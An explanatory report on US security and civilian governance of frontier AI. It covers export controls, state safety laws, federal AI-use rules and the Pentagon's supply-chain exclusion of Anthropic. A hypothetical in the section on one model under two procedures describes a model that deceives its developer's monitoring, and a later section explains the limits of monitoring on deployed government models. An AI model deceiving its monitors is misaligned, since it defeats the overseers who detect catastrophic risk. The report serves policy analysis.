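# How national-security agencies respond to advanced AI, and how this differs from civilian AI policy

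## The powers and institutions on each side

Governments handle advanced artificial intelligence through two bodies of law and practice. Civilian policy covers companies, consumers and ordinary public services, mostly through statutes, published rules and courts. National-security policy covers intelligence, defence and state secrets. Its officials can classify information, restrict who may receive a technology, refuse a supplier, or use powers that legislatures reserve for emergencies. The two overlap because the same few companies build the models that schools, banks and armies use. The United States is the main example here because many of the leading developers are American, and from 2024 to 2026 its government used both approaches on them, sometimes in the same month.

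### Frontier models and why security agencies care

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers train it on very large collections of data, and users apply the same model to many different tasks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes such models as advancing in scientific reasoning, autonomous decision-making and coding. That breadth explains why a product sold for office work interests an intelligence service. A model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and one that finds flaws in a company's software for engineers to fix can find them in a foreign ministry's software. Military staff can use the same model to compare supply routes or draft plans.

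National-security agencies see the same abilities as a threat when others have them. A criminal or a hostile state could use a model to break into banks and power grids, and a small group could get expert help with a biological or chemical weapon. A rival could also steal a model by copying its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and avoid paying for the training. Research can leak too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI controls, compares computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

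### Four security instruments

Classification is the legal marking of government information as secret, so that only people with clearance and a need to know may see it. The president sets the rules by executive order and delegates the marking to agency heads and their staff. Congress's intelligence committees can demand to see classified material. A person who sues under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge to examine a withheld document in private, though judges usually defer to the agency. The system mainly covers information the government owns or controls, with the exception of nuclear weapons data, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produced it. Mark and Scher treat that act as a precedent for AI research, but warn that courts would presume such a restraint on private researchers unconstitutional.

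Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, including, in some cases, foreign persons inside the United States. The Commerce Department holds this power for most commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It can issue a general rule or send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and court review, so a company's main options are to apply for the licence, negotiate, or sue on constitutional grounds.

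The government has influence as a customer because each agency chooses its suppliers and writes terms into its contracts. The Defense Department is the largest buyer, and the General Services Administration arranges many purchases for civilian agencies. An agency can also bar a supplier's products from government systems as a security risk, which is called a supply-chain exclusion. Losing bidders can normally protest to the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress, or to a specialised federal court. In some supply-chain cases, however, the defense secretary can withhold the reasons for the decision, which rules out a bid protest.

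Emergency powers are statutory powers that the president holds in reserve. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions with foreign parties. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president direct private production for national defence, though much of the Act needs no declared emergency. Congress can end a declared emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Courts are the stronger check on a president who goes beyond the statutes. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

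The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects national security systems (the government computers used for intelligence and military work). The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the Energy Department's laboratories hold the government's expertise on nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department has both national-security and civilian roles. It issues export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that tests AI models.

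Formal roles only partly show who makes decisions. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, though he does not oversee AI testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

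### The civilian baseline

A civilian regulator in the United States has only the powers that a legislature has given it, and Mark and Scher expect that a federal scheme for approving AI models would need a new act of Congress. To make a rule, the agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It usually publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes written comments from anyone. It must answer the significant comments and give reasons for the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. A company that the rule harms can ask a federal judge to strike it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

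Published standards provide the technical detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, also in the Commerce Department, writes many of them. They are often voluntary until a law or contract refers to them.

All of this often takes years for a major rule. Mark and Scher count the mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and AI progress among the largest obstacles to regulating AI this way. The delay also gives officials a reason to prefer the security instruments, and the 1946 act allows this because its notice-and-comment rules do not cover military functions, foreign-affairs functions or contracts. In 2026, Axios called the result "shadow AI policy", a mixture of export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing guidelines with few published standards behind it.

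### Three state laws

Congress had passed no national rules for frontier models by the time of that report, and three states had written or were writing their own. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws together a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer the same models in all three states and everywhere else.

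*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the legal archive AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

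Where the laws differ is mostly in deadlines, audits and fines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
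| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

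In all three states, theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model without physically harming anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading.

New York is still setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts. In September, the state's AI oversight office had one full-time appointee (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement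 unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let the developer require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, partly to protect national security. These conditions resemble those in a government reading room for secret files.

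Civilian AI policy also limits openness. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and all three let developers redact published documents on national-security grounds, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as the security concern allows. The laws also make exceptions that cover federal security work. Each excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

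The computing threshold may prove the weaker point. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Under these statutes, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so its developer does not have to publish a report when releasing it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* partly explains this: developers now get large gains from methods that regulators' compute counts often miss, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. California's lawmakers foresaw some of this and told the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January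 1, 2027. The fines are also small, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer large enough to owe it.

### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can direct federal agencies. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump also asked advisers to draft a bill overriding conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own purchasing of AI.

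The order's main example of a bad law is a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination. It names none of the frontier statutes, but two of its provisions could affect them. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace the states' own. New York and Illinois still went ahead with their laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have imposed federal duties on large developers and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state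 has recognised as at least equivalent. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

### One model, two procedures

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in California on March 1, 2027. The developer has already posted its safety framework on its website. By the release date, it must also publish a report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and states how much outside evaluators took part. Any reader can compare the report with the framework and complain to the attorney general if the two do not match.

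On May 1 the developer discovers that the model has deceived the company's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company has until May 16 to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public does not see that report and learns of the incident only from an anonymised summary in the office's next annual report, unless the company or an employee discloses it sooner. If the company misses the deadline, the attorney general can sue in an ordinary court.

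The same model could go through a voluntary federal security review before its release, of the kind a June 2026 executive order set up. Government testers would measure how well it can hack. The tests that set the threshold are classified, so outsiders could not judge whether the threshold is right or whether the model exceeded it. If the result alarmed officials, they could ask the company to delay the release or to supply only trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use a model before or instead of the general public. The Commerce Department could also send an "is informed" letter. Customers might know only that the model had missed its release date.

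California's procedure does not let any official block a model's release. A developer can publish a worrying assessment and release the model the same day if its own framework permits it. By contrast, an export-control letter can cut off foreign users within hours, and the company may have no published test result to use in contesting it.

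## Separate rules for civilian and security uses of AI

The United States has written separate rules for its government's own civilian and security uses of AI. In 2024, officials modelled the security rules on the civilian ones, and whole passages match. The civilian rules have since been revised once and remain public. President Trump rescinded the security rules in June 2026.

### Two rulebooks

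The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, writes the civilian rules. Congress required it to do so in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and a 2022 act added a requirement for a yearly inventory of AI uses. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) set out the first full rules under President Biden. In April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced it. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, came out the same day and replaced a separate Biden memorandum.

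On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which ordered a security counterpart to M-24-10. The detailed rules are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Both documents rested on presidential authority alone.

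Which rules apply depends on the computer system. The security rules covered AI that forms part of a national security system, a category that excludes routine business. An Army payroll program therefore falls under the civilian rules, while the Department of Homeland Security can have programs under either set. The framework was meant to place every federal use of AI under one set of rules or the other, but it left a gap. M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from its risk practices even on ordinary office systems, which the framework did not cover. If an intelligence agency used AI to sort job applications on such a system, OMB encouraged it to follow the civilian practices but did not require it to.

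### Bans, high-impact uses and waivers

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. An agency could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. It could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision. Intelligence reports based only on AI output had to carry a warning. Agencies could not use AI to infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone.

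Some of the other bans were weaker. The ban on detecting emotions had an exception for any "lawful and justified reason", and the bans on suppressing speech and on disadvantaging people because of their race or religion covered only acts that were already illegal. Even so, the security rules were stricter on this point, because OMB's memoranda contain no list of banned uses.

The framework placed "high-impact" uses in a tier below the banned ones. In these uses, AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. The framework listed seven kinds, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist, identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, continued to govern autonomous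 weapons.

Before a high-impact use, an agency had to document the purpose, benefits and risks, examine the data, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and make specific people accountable for decisions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. These duties took effect in late April 2025, 180 days after the framework's release and after the administration that wrote them had left office.

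Each agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a risk practice, but not a ban, for renewable periods of up to a year. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not the reasons for them.

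### Who tested the companies' models

NSM-25 also divided among agencies the testing of models that companies were preparing to sell. The AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was the developers' main contact in government. It led voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act autonomously. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested for nuclear and radiological risks and had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model.

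Agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. The arrangement thus centred on a civilian body, with the security agencies acting as specialists. But the institute had no say over the government's own security uses of AI, and an intelligence agency that wanted to adopt a model did its own evaluation.

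### The rules side by side

| | M-24-10 (2024–2025) | M-25-21 (since April 2025) | Security framework (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI outside national security systems | AI outside national security systems | AI inside national security systems |
| Inventory | Public and yearly; totals only for the Defense Department | Public and yearly; Defense Department and intelligence agencies exempt | High-impact uses only, sent to the national security adviser |
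| Impact assessment | Before use, with an independent evaluation | Before use, with an internal reviewer and a signature accepting the risk | Before use, with an independent evaluation where practicable |
| Notice to affected people | Public notice, and individual notice of adverse decisions | No general duty | Federal personnel only |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, where practicable, with an opt-out in many cases | Yes, when appropriate | Federal personnel only, where practicable |
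| Waivers | Report to OMB within 30 days; public summary | Report to OMB within 30 days; public summary | Report to the national security adviser within three days; public count |

OMB checks whether civilian agencies comply, and journalists, researchers and congressional staff can do some checking using the public inventories. On the security side, each agency's own AI officer, governance board and civil-liberties staff did most of the checking. The national security adviser, who received the inventories and waivers, works for the president and has an interest in the programs succeeding. Civil-liberties staff had to write a yearly report and release as much of it as secrecy allowed. Neither rulebook gives the public a right to sue over violations.

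Suppose a camera at a railway station compares every passing face with a watchlist, and officers stop anyone it matches. If a federal police agency runs it on a civilian system, M-25-21 presumes the use to be high-impact because it involves biometric identification in law enforcement and because it picks individuals out of a crowd in a public place. The agency must test the system, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, and have an official sign to accept the risk. It must also list the camera in its public inventory, unless the law protects that information. A passenger stopped after a false match should get a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. M-24-10 would also have required the agency to check whether the system made more mistakes with some demographic groups, and normally to tell the passenger that AI had contributed to the decision.

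Under the 2024 framework, an intelligence agency running the same camera as part of a national security system would have done much of the same testing. The framework's own list included real-time identification, and the framework also borrowed the list in M-24-10 for activities inside the United States or affecting Americans. Neither list covered a later search of stored footage of foreigners abroad, so the agency would have had to judge whether the search met the general definition. The agency would have sent its inventory entry to the White House instead of posting it on a website. The framework would have given the stopped passenger no right to learn that software had made the match, or to appeal.

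In 2025, the civilian rules on giving notice moved closer to the security rules. The largest remaining difference for the passenger was the public record, which at least lets a lawyer or reporter find out that the camera exists.

### What survived after January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement for developers. The civilian and national-security rules both grew out of that order, but revoking it did not end either set. Ten weeks later, OMB replaced its civilian memo, M-24-10, but kept the system of AI officers, public inventories, impact assessments and waivers. OMB dropped the general requirements to notify people and offer them an opt-out, and gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the remaining practices.

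NSM-25 stayed formally in force for another 14 months, but the new administration showed little sign of supporting it. A footnote in M-25-21 refers agencies to the policies that govern national security systems. It lists the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, but not NSM-25 or the framework.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, 2026, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out NSM-25, so the phrase almost certainly covers it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security rules for such systems,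 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI that is consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, September 3.

Biden ordered his officials to publish the framework, but Trump's memorandum doesn't require them to publish the replacement. From the published documents, an outsider in late 2026 can establish that M-25-21 and M-25-22 govern civilian systems, that the nine bans are gone, and that Directive 3000.09 remains in effect, subject to a revision that was also due in September. An outsider would find it much harder to establish what now limits an intelligence agency's face matching. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying privacy law, which they already had to do.

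The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* requires cybersecurity rules for national security systems to equal or exceed those for other federal systems, but NSPM-11 sets no similar minimum for protecting people from the government's AI. NSPM-11 also gives the security agencies more responsibility for testing. It directs the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to write the standard test methods for security uses, and assigns no task to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A separate order three days earlier had given the NSA a role in designating powerful models.

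Observers disagree about where policy is heading. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, argues that NSPM-11 pays lip service to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, describes the memorandum as a push for faster adoption that revokes certain Biden-era restrictions. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 and the order of June 2 as a more cautious, custodial turn after a period when companies were fairly unrestricted. These readings are compatible because Klare is mainly describing the government's control over the companies, which increased, while EPIC is mainly describing the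 limits on the government's own conduct, which became vaguer.

The law probably explains why the two sets of rules were treated differently. Congress had ordered OMB to issue civilian guidance and agencies to keep inventories, so a new president could rewrite the guidance but could not simply drop it. One sentence from the president was enough to drop the security framework.

### The exemptions in European law

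European lawmakers drew a similar boundary, but based it on purpose rather than on the computer system. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a private contractor or a ministry. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, a supplier that offers the same system to police and intelligence services must comply with the Act, and so must a police force that uses a system borrowed from the military. At the railway station, the Act generally bars police from identifying faces live. The exceptions include searching for a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent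 authority first. If an intelligence service runs the camera purely for national security, neither the ban nor the approval requirement applies. Article 2(3) does not assign anyone to verify that the purpose is exclusive.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A state that uses the national security exemption is still bound by its older human-rights obligations, but not by the convention's specific duties to assess risks, keep records and offer a way to complain.

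### The case for the exemptions

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for separate rules. If an intelligence service published which border crossings used face matching, and how often it failed, a foreign agent could choose another crossing or learn to defeat the software. Notifying each person subject to the software would be worse, since it would tell a suspect that someone was watching.

The Trump White House puts more weight on speed. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while rivals built military AI with little regard for civil liberties. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the 2024 memorandum as the country's first strategy for using AI's power and managing its risks, Newsday reported. He also wanted faster adoption, but he argued at the time that clear rules would speed agencies up, because officials who are unsure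 what they may do tend to hold back. His argument supports separate rules for security agencies, but gives no reason to make them fewer or vaguer.

EU governments defended separate rules mostly on the grounds that security uses already have their own oversight. The treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act's recitals call public international law the more suitable framework for military AI. In the United States, defenders can point to congressional committees, inspectors general and the special court that approves some foreign-intelligence surveillance. These bodies have real powers, but the court rules on the collection of communications and does not certify the error rate of a face-matching tool. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its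 three Democratic members.

### The case against them

Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected even to the 2024 framework because it left national security agencies to police themselves. His objection is stronger now that the framework is gone. Independent oversight would also address much of the secrecy argument, because an inspector with a security clearance could review an inventory that agencies have good reason to hide from the public. Britain already has similar oversight for surveillance. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the approval of intelligence warrants and inspections of the agencies that use them.

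In Europe, the lawyer Douwe Korff argued against blanket exclusions for national security in a 2022 opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group. He could cite a 2020 judgment in which the EU's top court held that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telephone companies to hand over data for national security. On that reasoning, a security purpose does not automatically remove a private company's work from EU law. The AI Act nevertheless extends its national-security exemption to private suppliers.

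The same software can also move from civilian to security rules without changing. A Homeland Security office could move a face-matching program from a civilian network to a national security system, and the public inventory and appeal process would no longer apply, even though the cameras, watchlist and error rate were the same. NSPM-11 makes it more likely that civilian and security agencies will use the same software, because it directs security agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several vendors. Developers' own usage limits may not make up for the lost safeguards. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable a system the military depends on, and the Pentagon was already pressing suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

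## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would have let the government use its models for any legal purpose, regardless of the company's own usage limits. Within a week, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts under two different statutes, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

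### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputed these facts in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the affair.

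In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider rollout of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have satisfied Anthropic, because some of the surveillance it feared might be legal.

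On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon was therefore objecting to a supplier setting these prohibitions, not openly asking to do either thing.

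Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

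At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Civilian agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also began cutting off Claude.

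The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The department's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. The San Francisco court dates this order March 5, but the appeals court in Washington dates it March 6.

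### How a commercial model runs on a classified network

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Whether a developer can do that depends on how the military installs the model.

Ordinary customers send requests to a service that the developer monitors, but national-security users get Claude Gov, a set of models made for them, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then run their own security tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would do. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation. Once the department approves the model, the department or the contractor deploys it.

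The installed copy does not learn from use or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also cannot send a patch the way a maker of conventional software would, so it has to train a replacement, which the department again tests and approves.

Anthropic also cannot monitor how people use Claude Gov. On the commercial service, its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot block anything. The two prohibitions were therefore only contract terms. If an analyst used Claude to build files on thousands of Americans, the company would learn of it only if someone who knew told it.

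The developer's training still influences the model after delivery. If training has made a model refuse certain requests, the installed copy will refuse them too. Testers can look for such refusals and reject the model, but a department that wants the newest version has to accept it as the developer trained it. The two courts differed greatly on how much this influence mattered.

One episode shows how little a developer can know about how its model is used. Michael's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeals ruling, cites media reports in the court file that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about its technology's part in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's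 president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or morals.

### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth relied on two laws that allow supply-chain exclusions. Congress passed the first in 2010 for the Defense Department alone, and it is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which any agency head can use. The two laws define supply-chain risk differently.

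| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
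| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Notice to the company | None required beforehand by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

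The 2010 statute requires checks inside the government instead of advance notice to the company. The secretary must consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. In the San Francisco ruling, Judge Rita Lin suggested that Congress probably left out advance notice because it had foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, few of whom have due-process rights in the United States.

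*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company contesting an exclusion under the 2018 act goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, without a trial judge hearing evidence first. On March 9, Anthropic filed there and also sued in San Francisco over the 2010 statute and the two social-media directives.

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the designation under the 2010 statute, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it heard the case. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The orders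 left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies, as MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that month.

### The San Francisco ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her main point about the 2010 statute concerned the word "adversary". She read the definition as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and kept to them. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract.

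She also found that Hegseth had skipped the statute's checks. He had asserted that no milder measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees included any discussion of one. Michael, the negotiator, provided the risk assessment, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had moved that work to his office, but nobody had changed the regulation.

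The government had also changed its account of the danger. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer, government lawyers accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but the government still distrusted the company. Lin concluded that fear of hypothetical sabotage could not support the finding, especially because the Pentagon decides when to install new versions.

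The constitutional part of the ruling is broader. Lin applied a First Amendment test that requires a company to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then show that it would have done the same without the speech. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if the dispute had really been about speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion because she thought officials might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

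On due process, she held that the department should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's response before acting, since the matter was not urgent. A few days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had required similar notice for Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. With notice, Anthropic might have corrected the mistaken belief that it could access a deployed model.

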